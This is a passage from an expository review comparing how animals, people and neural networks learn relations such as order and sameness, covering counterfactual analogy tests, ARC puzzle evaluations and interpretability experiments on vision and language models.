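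They tested this by fine-tuning four small language models to judge which of two sports teams, or two poker hands, would probably win. When the training pairs contained no exception to the order, the models generalised to new pairs. When there was an exception, they still did well within the groups of items above and below the loop, but their answers for pairs that spanned it were inconsistent, and some were systematically wrong. Stronger limits on how much the weights could change eventually produced the predicted error. This error is better evidence for ranks than success on B–D, because few other explanations would predict it.

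### Learned orders and orders in a prompt

These language models learned the order through changes to their weights, whereas GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed and it had to use earlier messages in the conversation. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two situations in small transformers, using seven images of handwritten characters.

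When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks stored it in their weights, chose correctly on distant pairs and showed a distance effect. Other networks received a new order with each problem, as a list of neighbouring pairs. They were trained only on questions about those pairs, and learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They failed on distant pairs unless one item was at either end of the order, which is easy to spot because such an item always wins or always loses.

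This could explain GPT-4o's result, since matching and copying would give perfect answers on the training pairs and no answer for B–D. But the networks could learn to handle distant pairs when their training included them, so using an order given in the input doesn't rule out transitive inference. Larger language models also did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle.

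In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people use both approaches. Forty people learned the order of seven items from feedback. When tested on them from memory, they were more accurate on pairs further apart in the order. When they saw new items with the relations on the screen, they were slower and less accurate on those pairs, as expected if they worked through the relations one at a time.

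Most of the language models in the study showed the same contrast. They did better on distant pairs when asked about familiar facts, such as which country has more people, but 15 of 18 did worse on distant pairs when the prompt gave relations between new names. GPT-4o, however, showed the usual distance effect even with random strings. The models and prompts differed, so the reason for this discrepancy is unclear.

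To test whether networks rely on ranks, Russin and colleagues also erased the direction in the networks' internal activity that encoded the familiar order. Accuracy on that order fell, but the networks could still reason through relations in the prompt. Disabling the parts that read those relations impaired reasoning from the prompt but not accuracy on the familiar order. A network can therefore store a learned order as ranks and use a separate mechanism to work out a new one.

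### Is a rank value a shortcut?

Average reward is a shortcut because it is higher for B than for D only as a result of the training schedule and the animal's own mistakes. An experimenter can make it higher for D by changing the rewards. Spence's net tendencies are also a shortcut because they fail on sizes far from the training pair.

Accurate ranks can't fail in this way. Any strict order of a finite set can be written as one number per item, and comparing two items' numbers always gives their correct order. The ranks contain exactly the same information as the order, so an experimenter can't make the two conflict. A single rank also doesn't determine a choice, because the subject has to compare it with another. Ranks are therefore a fair representation of the order among the items that have them.

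Learned ranks do not represent transitivity as a general rule. A subject that has ranks for seven photographs can't use them to order seven new ones, and would tend to impose an order even on a relation that contains loops. Ranks for different orders may also have little in common. Singh found that the directions tracking digits, months and size words in a pretrained language model were nearly at right angles to one another, and so saw no sign of a single direction for order in general.

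To test whether a subject has learned more than ranks, an experiment must require it to combine relations it has not combined before. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which animals joined two separately learned lists after training on a single linking pair. Suppose the lists are A to E and F to J, and the animal learns that E beats F. Changing only the ranks of E and F would not put D above G, so the animal must adjust the ranks of the other items too. It could do this by refitting the ranks to all the pairs it remembers or by reasoning from the link. The reversed distance effect would be evidence of such reasoning, but Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown it.

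## How can a stimulus be new to a model trained on the internet?

Rane and colleagues presented animals to GPT-4o in their true order of size. The model could have answered using either the prompt or information about animals learned in training, so its correct answers don't show which source it used.

A researcher testing a laboratory pigeon knows roughly what the bird has seen, and an ordinary transfer test depends on that knowledge. Large language models learn from an enormous amount of public text, and their developers seldom disclose all of it, so an experimenter can't be sure that any particular item is new to a model.

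The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes two forms of this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In data contamination, the training data include the test questions. In approximate retrieval, the model has seen similar questions and can piece together an answer from them. Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out, because searching the training data for the exact question would not detect it. It resembles stimulus generalisation in pigeons, except that nobody has a list of the stimuli the model has already seen.

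### Substitutes for novelty

Researchers who can't check a model's training data try to build items that are unlikely to be in it. A nonsense label, such as Minegishi and colleagues' "XXX", has no meaning for the model to recall, although the pictures it describes may still be familiar. An invented symbol system is more novel, since the model has to learn the order of the symbols from the prompt.

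Another method is to alter a convention in a familiar problem. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls these altered problems counterfactual tasks. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while one that relies on patterns specific to base 10 should do worse. GPT-4 and three other models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but the paper concludes that their ability depended at least partly on the usual conventions.

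A lower score supports that conclusion only if the altered task isn't harder in itself. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9. Experimenters can control for this by giving both versions to people, or by checking separately that the model understands the new convention.

### One analogy in two alphabets

The best-known dispute about altered problems concerns letter-string analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next letter in the alphabet.

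The same problem can be set in a permuted alphabet, which the prompt lists in full. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) used one that begins x y l k w b f z t n and later contains the sequence q a h v g m.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Permuted alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | q a h v → q a h g |
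| Problem | i j k l → ? | k w b f → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | k w b z |

A model that used the ordinary alphabet would answer k w b g, because g normally follows f. The permuted alphabet therefore puts the remembered order in conflict with the order in the prompt, much as the red triangle and red square put colour in conflict with shape. With an alphabet of symbols such as % and &, the model has no remembered order to use.

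Slightly permuting the alphabet can fail to reveal that a model is relying on the usual letter order. One prompt in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) uses an alphabet that swaps only b and u. The example changes a u c d to a u c e, and the model must change i j k l in the same way. The answer is i j k m in either alphabet, so a model could ignore the new order and still be right.

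### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on letter-string analogies and three other kinds of analogy. The model matched or exceeded the average person on several types of problem without training on the task, and they concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

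Lewis and Mitchell tested whether that ability carried over to unfamiliar alphabets. They made 28 permuted alphabets, with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and nine alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols.

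The contrast was weaker on harder problems, in which the second string might be longer, reversed or made of numbers. One of these changes reduced people's average accuracy to 36%, and their accuracy also dropped when that change was combined with symbols. The evidence that people are robust to a new alphabet therefore comes mainly from the easiest problems.

Webb and colleagues replied that many of their original problems could not have been on the internet, because they had invented them for the study. They also proposed another reason for the models' difficulty with permuted alphabets. A model has to work out the position of each letter in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at counting.

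To test this, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up letters' positions, and it solved the problems about as often as people did. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The problems had been public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the researchers also made a new alphabet, and the model with code did almost as well on it.

Some of the model's errors also followed a sensible rule. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the model must change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting the letters by the permuted alphabet gives j r q a h, which counts as correct. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and it gives h a q r j. Of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code, 23 fitted a valid alternative rule of this kind.

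This is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply a relation to an order it had not memorised, but weaker evidence that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The version without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length in writing. Written reasoning alone greatly changed some models' choices in Minegishi and colleagues' task, and it may have helped here too. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, so they could use the new order at least one step at a time.

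Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests is harder to explain by counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the blank in a three-by-three grid, such as one with the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 _. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4, but moving the blank away from the bottom-right corner reduced its accuracy from 81% to 48%. People did no worse when the blank was elsewhere. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix, so it seems to have depended on the usual layout.

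The symbol result, by contrast, fits the counting account quite well. Lewis and Mitchell left out matrices in which the digits went up or down, since symbols have no natural order. To solve the rest, the model had to work out which items matched or recurred, but it did not have to find positions in a list.

### Do newer models still depend on familiar symbols?

The models in this exchange are several generations old, and there seem to be no published results for current models on the permuted alphabets. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), which also tested older models, reports that children and adults transferred letter-string analogies to Greek letters and to symbols, while the language models did not.

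The closest recent evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced each digit in ARC puzzles with a symbol such as ! or &, which leaves the puzzles' rules unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC set and from 23% to 15% on a harder sequel. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits when it was trained on ARC puzzles.

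Even a much stronger model lost accuracy with unfamiliar symbols, but it still solved most of the original puzzles, which is hard to explain by memory of digit grids. Part of the loss may come from the symbols themselves, if models process rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of digits. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because the grids would change but the characters would stay familiar.

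### Scoring the rule separately from the answer

Beger and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule they had found in words, along with an output grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, including "same and different" and "above and below". The researchers sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples.

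One puzzle shows a row of colours, coded as digits, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer. For a row coded 2, 4, 7, the rule gives 4, which is in the middle. But if the row had different colours, coded 4, 2, 7, the rule would still give 4 when the answer is 2. The digits were only labels for colours, so their numerical order was an unintended cue.

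The table shows how many answers were correct and what kind of rule accompanied the correct ones. The models could run Python code. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw pictures.

| Solver and input | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule did not fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
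| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

With text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule. Beger and colleagues report 7% for people, but that figure treats every unclassified rule as acceptable. Leaving those rules out raises it to 9%, and counting them all as unintended would raise it to 26%, close to o3's 27%. The unclassified rules were probably not all unintended, but they make the gap less certain than the reported figures suggest.

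With images, by contrast, the models gave few correct answers but often found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule on 40% of the puzzles and solved 29%, while Gemini stated it on 23.5% and solved 6%. The models often misread the grid's size or put objects in slightly the wrong place. The percentages for Claude and Gemini in the image rows are rough because each is based on only about 30 correct answers.

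*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also separates finding a rule from applying it. Its models found slightly better rules when they saw the ARC examples as images, but applied rules more accurately in text. Beger and colleagues' models, by contrast, stated the intended rule more often when the puzzles were given as text. The two studies used different puzzles, and the first judged a rule by the answers it led to, while the second relied on human judgement. Both found that images make it harder to apply a rule.

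When the models were given the "same and different" puzzles as images, 48% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with an average of 27% across all concepts. Scoring only the models' answers would not have revealed this difference.

### Five uses of one rule

A solver that has learned a rule should be able to do more with it than produce one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five further uses of the rule in each ARC puzzle:

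- writing a program that carries out the rule
- judging whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- inventing a new pair that follows it
- repairing a pair that breaks it
- working backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The study used 400 published puzzles, which were probably in some of the models' training data, and 50 new handmade ones. The table compares results on the ordinary ARC test with success on all five uses.

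| Model | Published: ordinary test | Published: all five uses | New: ordinary test | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |

Familiarity with the published puzzles may explain the drop on the new ones, but the new puzzles are probably harder as well. The team kept a puzzle if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, and did not measure how often people in general succeed. Without that measurement, we don't know how much of the drop is due to novelty.

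Requiring five successes also lowers any score. A model that passed each use 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. Beger and colleagues tested whether varied questions reveal more failures than repeated ones, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. Asking for each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they asked for a single use five times. The difference almost disappeared when they left out the task of inventing a pair, so the result only modestly supports the idea that the five uses test something repetition would miss.

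The new puzzles also showed how closely the models had tracked the rules. The models wrongly accepted between 47% and 71% of pairs containing a mistake that a person had made or designed. They were much better at rejecting most computer-generated mistakes. The human mistakes often came from a related but incorrect rule, which made them near misses, like the mirror images that Tartaglini and colleagues' network classified as "same".

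### How far can a stated rule be trusted?

A model might produce its answer in one way and then describe a different one. Beger and colleagues compared the models' stated rules for ConceptARC puzzles with their output grids, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases for every model, whether the grid was right or wrong. This rules out careless description, but many rules can produce the same grid, so a match on one puzzle doesn't show which one the model used.

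According to Beger and colleagues' figures for o3 with text, the model also answered correctly more often when it gave an intended rule (about 96% of the time) than when it gave an unintended one (about 55%). We would have less reason to expect such a large difference if o3 made up its rules after answering. Some of the difference may arise because easy puzzles lead to both intended rules and correct answers.

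When the models tried 48 of the puzzles three times each, their rules fell into the same group on all three attempts for only 54–56% of the puzzles. A stated rule is therefore better evidence about a particular answer than about a model's usual way of solving a puzzle.

*PotARCin* claims that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. Its evidence is that, on the published puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but got another use of the rule wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. That figure is almost guaranteed to be low, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer.

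The models' error rates after writing a correct program are more informative. On the published puzzles, they misjudged 7% of the pairs, and failed on 16% of attempts to invent a pair and 10% of attempts to work backwards. On the new puzzles, these figures were 19%, 40% and 30%. The models did each task in a fresh conversation, without seeing their earlier program, so some errors may come from inferring a different rule the second time, and others from failing to apply the right one.

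A stronger test would use the stated rule to predict a mistake. After Claude stated its rule about the second-smallest value, the experimenter could show it a row coded 4, 2, 7 in the same conversation. If Claude answered 4, its stated rule would explain the error, but the intended rule would not. If it answered 2, it had probably not been relying on the numerical order of the digits, despite the rule it stated.

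## Can looking inside a network settle what behaviour cannot?

The rule a model states is also part of its behaviour, and very different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Systems B and D in the opening example behave identically until someone tilts a triangle. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the internal activity of vision transformers to find out which procedures the models used.

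In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property such as sameness. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

### Reading a property out

A linear probe tests the first condition. The network's activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, h. The probe has one list of weights for each answer. It multiplies h by each list, number by number, adds up the products and picks the answer with the higher total:

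"same": w_same · h  "different": w_diff · h

The researcher trains the probe's weights on labelled pictures and tests them on new ones. If the probe succeeds, a simple weighted sum can extract the answer from the network's activity. A more powerful probe might compute sameness itself from separate descriptions of the two objects, so its success would reveal less about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a long, unresolved dispute about how complex a probe should be.

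Even a simple probe can't show that the network uses what the probe reads. System C compares only colours, but if its early layers also recorded shape, a probe could read the shapes. Recordings from animals have the same limitation. A bee's brain responds less strongly to a repeated stimulus, but that alone doesn't show that the bee uses the weaker response to choose.

### Copying a colour from one picture to another

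Testing whether a network uses the information it encodes requires a causal intervention. Suppose a picture shows an orange cross and a brown cross, and the network correctly answers "different". A second picture shows a brown object beside an object that doesn't match it, so the network answers "different" again. The researcher replaces the activity that encodes orange in the first picture with the activity that encodes brown in the second. If the network now answers "same" for the first picture, the copied activity carried colour, and the network used it. The researcher can't have copied a finished answer, because the answer to the second picture was also "different".

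The difficulty is finding the activity that encodes colour, since each number in the list may depend on several properties at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method called distributed alignment search. It rotates the list of numbers, swaps some of the results, and rotates the list back:

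h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ Rh_base + m ⊙ Rh_source]

R is the rotation, ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and m is 1 for the numbers to swap and 0 for the others. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R until the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible. Lepori and colleagues' version also adjusts m.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example of why the rotation matters. Their network should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units each mix the inputs, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) produce −0.34 and 0.94, while (1, 1) produces 0.60 and 1.28. If the first unit stored just the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) case into the (0, 1) case would change the answer to "true". But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". After a rotation of 20 degrees, the first number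 equals the first input, and copying it does change the answer to "true". A researcher who tested only single units would wrongly conclude that the network didn't keep the two inputs separate.

### Encoding objects, then comparing them

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on pictures of objects that came in 16 shapes and 16 colours. They added random variation to the pixels, so two objects of the same colour never matched exactly. One task was to determine whether two objects had the same shape and colour. The other, which they call relational match-to-sample, was to determine whether two pairs had the same relation, as in Puebla and Bowers's second-order task. On new pictures, a CLIP-pretrained transformer scored 99.3% on the first task and 98.3% on the second.

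Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between patches. Lepori and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention went from an object's patches to patches outside that object. In the first six of the CLIP transformer's 12 layers, most heads kept information within objects. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked at layer 6 (counting from 0), or at layer 5 in the relational task, where attention between the pairs peaked in a later layer.

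The swaps are better evidence than attention patterns, which show where information can travel but not what the network does with it. In the early layers, Lepori and colleagues could change an object's colour or shape without disturbing the other. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps worked no better than chance. As a control, they copied activity from the wrong object in the second picture, and this also changed the answers no more often than chance.

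Networks can do well on these tasks without two clear stages. Transformers pretrained with two other methods, DINO and MAE, mixed both kinds of attention throughout their layers but still scored 87.7% and 93.4% on the relational task. An ImageNet-pretrained transformer with roughly the two-stage pattern scored 89.3%.

The two stages don't guarantee transfer either. DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on 142 million images, showed both stages even when it processed photorealistic scenes of objects on a table. But it scored 48% on those scenes, where guessing would score 50%, while the CLIP transformer scored 93.9%. Researchers who find that a network compares objects still need a transfer test to learn which objects it can compare correctly.

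### Comparing colours that don't exist

Internal interventions can also give a network values that no picture contains. Lepori and colleagues used pictures of two objects that differed only in colour or only in shape, and replaced the network's activity for that property in both objects with the same invented list of numbers. A fully general comparison should then give "same", whatever the numbers are. They also put two different invented lists into matching objects, which should give "different".

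| How they made the invented activity | Result in the CLIP transformer |
|---|---|
| Adding the activity for two real objects | Worked best |
| Averaging the activity for two real objects | Worked partly |
| Drawing each number at random from its usual range | Limited success |
| Drawing every number from one standard random distribution | No success |

The success with sums shows that the network had not simply memorised which colours and shapes match. But its comparison worked only for a limited range of values, much as the pigeons' at first worked only for pictures that resembled their training set.

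The failure with random numbers may make the comparison look narrower than it is, because such unusual activity might disrupt later layers whatever task they perform. An experimenter could test this by giving two objects the same random colour activity and checking whether the network still detects a difference in shape.

Lepori and colleagues also put the same random list in all four patches that each object covered, whereas the sums kept the natural differences between patches. This difference probably doesn't explain the failure, because a transformer with larger patches, one per object, gave broadly similar results.

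### Single directions for "same" and "different"

In the relational task, Lepori and colleagues trained a probe to read the network's judgement of each pair, then used the probe's weights to change that judgement. The weights for "different" define a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding that direction to the activity of a matching pair should make the network treat the pair as mismatched:

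h_new = h + w_diff

If both pairs matched to begin with, the overall answer should change from "same" to "different".

This worked reliably at layer 5 of the CLIP transformer. The same two directions worked for pairs of objects in various shapes and colours, so they did not depend on particular objects. As a control, Lepori and colleagues added the "same" direction to pairs that already matched and the "different" direction to pairs that already differed. This had little effect, so adding any direction at all was not enough to change the answer.

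At layer 5, the evidence meets all three conditions for representation. The probe could read the judgement, changing the judgement affected the answer, and the network could be made to treat a matching pair as mismatched. The single direction for "different" also gives all mismatched pairs the common label that relational matching requires. But the test pictures used the same 16 shapes and colours as the training pictures, so this experiment doesn't show that the directions would work for other kinds of object.

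The later layers illustrate the weakness of probes. The probe could still read the judgement from the objects' patches with high accuracy through the rest of the network, but soon after layer 5, adding the directions there no longer changed the answer. By then, most attention from those patches went to the background, so the network may have moved the judgement there.

DINOv2 gave similar results, but the intervention worked much less well on the DINO, ImageNet and MAE transformers. These networks still usually judged the pairs correctly, so they may have encoded the relation in a way that depended on the objects.

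### Training a network to have both stages

Researchers can also test how important the two stages are by building them into a network that lacks them. Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, and added two losses, which are penalties that the network is trained to reduce.

The object loss encouraged layer 3 to store shape in one half of its activity and colour in the other. The attention loss encouraged the network to attend first within objects, then between the objects in a pair and finally, in the relational task, between pairs. The table shows accuracy on new pictures, with accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour in brackets.

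| Added loss | Same-different | Relational task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% (76.0%) | 50.1% (50.0%) |
| Object loss | 94.6% (86.1%) | 54.4% (54.1%) |
| Attention loss | 93.9% (92.3%) | 50.1% (50.1%) |
| Both | – | 94.1% (77.4%) |

Either loss alone was enough for the same-different task, but the relational task required both. In a separate breakdown, the full combination scored 91.4%. Accuracy fell to 49.9% without the part that encouraged comparison within pairs, but only to 87.7% without the part that encouraged attention within objects.

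This is good evidence that poor object descriptions and missing comparisons can each prevent a network from learning the relational task. It doesn't show that a network can discover both stages from the task alone, because the object loss also supplied labels for each object's shape and colour. On unseen combinations, the trained network still scored far below the CLIP transformer's 98.3%.

### A stored relation or two stored items?

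A successful swap can still be misinterpreted. The swapped activity may seem to encode a relation but contain only descriptions of the two items, from which a later layer computes the relation.

Geiger and colleagues tested for this in a small network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of random lists had the same relation. Swapping the activity that seemed to encode whether each pair matched produced the predicted answer up to 100% of the time. They then searched the activity that seemed to encode the first pair's relation for a part that encoded one item's identity. Swapping that part produced the predicted answer only about 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

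The result was different for BERT, which was tested on sentences differing by one word. Some of its activity seemed to encode whether one word entailed the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this activity split almost perfectly into descriptions of the two words, with swaps working 97–98% of the time, so it stored a pair of items rather than a relation between them.

Geiger and colleagues measured the success rates on the same data they used to find the rotations, so the rates may be somewhat too high. The contrast between the two networks is still large. Checking whether a supposed representation of a relation encodes the individual items would be a useful control in studies of larger models.

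### A method that can find any procedure

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any procedure to any network that solves the task if they may use any reversible transformation instead of only a rotation. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible answer, given the right pattern of activity. A sufficiently complex transformation can then identify the input, compute what the procedure would do, and produce activity that makes the network give that answer, so the computation attributed to the network would take place in the transformation.

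They also tested this on the task of comparing two pairs of lists. With their most complex transformation, swaps produced the predicted answers more than 80% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. In a trained network, rotations worked well in the first layer and much less well in the third, while a complex transformation worked almost perfectly in every layer. The layer where a network seems to compute a relation can therefore depend on which transformation the researcher allows.

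Complex transformations did not always succeed. When Sutter and colleagues looked for a procedure that stored the first item and left all comparisons for later, success stayed around 50%. They think their transformation was too limited to find it. They proved that a matching transformation exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Restricting the search to rotations reduces the problem but does not remove it. Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that rotations failed in small untrained networks but began to work as the hidden layer became far larger than the input. To check for this, researchers could repeat Lepori and colleagues' colour swaps on an untrained transformer of the same size. Rotations can also miss information that a network encodes in a more complicated way.

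In their reply to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues accept that an arbitrary transformation lets researchers control the network's answers. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict how the network will respond to new inputs. If a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by judging each pair, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart.

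A researcher could therefore test whether the intervention transfers by finding the rotation for colour using 12 colours and then trying to swap the other four. If the swaps still worked, the rotation would be more likely to reflect how the network encodes colour than a pattern the search had fitted to its examples.

### Objects and relations in vision-language models

Minegishi and colleagues also found an early object stage and a later relational stage in vision-language models performing their matching task. At each layer, they measured how similar the model's activity was for each pair of the four pictures in a trial. A layer got a high object score if the object match was especially close to the two samples, and a high relational score if the relational match was.

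In two mid-sized models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the object score was higher in the early layers and the relational score was higher in the later ones. The switch came about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. In the 0.8B model, the object score was around 0.6 to 0.8 and the relational score around −0.6 at every depth.

The two scores are not independent. Four pictures give only six pairwise similarities, and each score compares these with a template that marks two of them. The templates have no marked pairs in common, so their correlation is −0.5. A high object score therefore tends to lower the relational score, even if the network has no separate process that suppresses relations.

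The scores also don't predict choices reliably. The 0.8B model organised the pictures by their objects throughout, but it chose the relational match 50% of the time instead of preferring the object match. InternVL3-14B chose the relational match far more often as the number of objects grew, but the largest gap between its two scores correlated only weakly with that number (0.15, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 in five other models).

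Uniform shape could also contribute to the relational score, because Minegishi and colleagues' control for this cue tested the models' choices, not these similarities.

### Removing three attention heads

Minegishi and colleagues tested which attention heads in Gemma-4-26B affect its choice. They ran each trial with the relational match as Image A and again as Image B, then copied one head's output at a time from the second run into the first. Most heads had almost no effect on the model's preference between "A" and "B". The head with the largest effect in favour of the relational match was in layer 28 of 30, while one in layer 12 had a strong effect in the opposite direction.

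They then set the outputs of the most important relational heads to zero. Each result comes from 60 judgements.

| Heads removed | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

The model evidently needed these heads to answer directly, but they may not compute the relation. The two runs differed in which letter was correct, so a head that merely passed the chosen letter to the output would also have a large effect. The strongest head's position near the end of the model fits this explanation, as does the score of 50%, which a model would get by always giving the same letter.

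The results with written reasoning show that the model could still detect the relation without these three heads. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that with written reasoning the model reaches the answer by a different route, which they did not trace. A better test of what the heads do would have the model name a pattern instead of answering "A" or "B".

Minegishi and colleagues also tested the heads on ARC puzzles. Removing the three strongest relational heads reduced the share of correct grid cells more than removing three random heads did, in both Gemma-4-26B and the larger Gemma-4-31B. This shows that the heads matter beyond the original stimuli, but they could be generally important for turning pictures into answers. Removing heads that are equally important for a task without relations would be a stricter comparison.

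Minegishi and colleagues use "circuit" to mean layers and heads that have a recognisable pattern of activity and a measurable effect on the choice. A stricter use of the word would require a full account of which components compute what and how they pass on the results. Their evidence supports the looser claim that a few late heads strongly affect direct answers, but it doesn't yet explain how the model gets from the colours and sizes in a picture to a pattern such as ABA.

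### Keeping each object's features together

Before a model can compare objects, it has to keep track of which features belong to which object. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B first locates the relevant object and then uses its position to retrieve its colour and shape. The position works as an index that stays the same whatever the object looks like.

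They tested this by asking the model for the colour of a particular shape in a picture of four objects. They estimated the difference between two positions' indices by averaging over many pictures, then used it to swap the indices of two objects. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93–99% of the time, depending on the positions.

The position indices were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. When the model had to describe the one object missing from a caption, its accuracy with nine objects was 99% if their features were distinct and 89% if they overlapped. With 16 objects, accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weaker indices with average activity from pictures of distinct objects, which raised accuracy on overlapping objects to 94% with nine objects and 70% with 16.

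This mechanism is abstract in that the index doesn't depend on an object's features, but it doesn't determine whether objects match. It suggests that a relational test could also underestimate a model that can compare two colours but assigns one to the wrong object, especially in displays where many features repeat. The results come from a single model, so other models may handle this step differently.

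### What lesions and recordings can show

Researchers use similar methods on animals. A recording, like a probe, can show what information is present in the brain. Damaging part of the brain (a lesion), like removing an attention head, can show whether an ability depends on that part. Both kinds of removal can mislead, because an animal or a network that fails afterwards may still be able to judge the relation but have lost something it needs to respond.

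Networks allow much more precise experiments than brains do. A researcher can remove an attention head, restore it, and repeat the same trial, or copy the activity for a single colour from one trial to another. Geiger and colleagues point out that access to a network's activity is limited mainly by the computing power needed to study it, while access to a living brain is far more restricted. But they also cite many authors who doubted that even unlimited access to the brain would be enough to explain thought. Researchers still have to propose a procedure that the network might be following before an experiment can test it.

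Looking inside a model also requires access to its weights. Minegishi and colleagues could intervene on Gemma-4-26B because Google published its weights, but they could study GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only through their answers. Researchers outside the companies still have to rely on behavioural tests for these models.

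## When does a test wrongly deny that a system grasps a relation?

Behavioural tests can also miss an ability that a subject has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A competent subject can perform badly, the reverse of Clever Hans, who performed well at arithmetic without competence.

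A low score can mislead researchers in two ways. The subject may have learned the relation but be unable to show it because of some other feature of the test. Or the subject may not have learned it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that no animal of that species, or no network of that type, could.

### Fear of new stimuli

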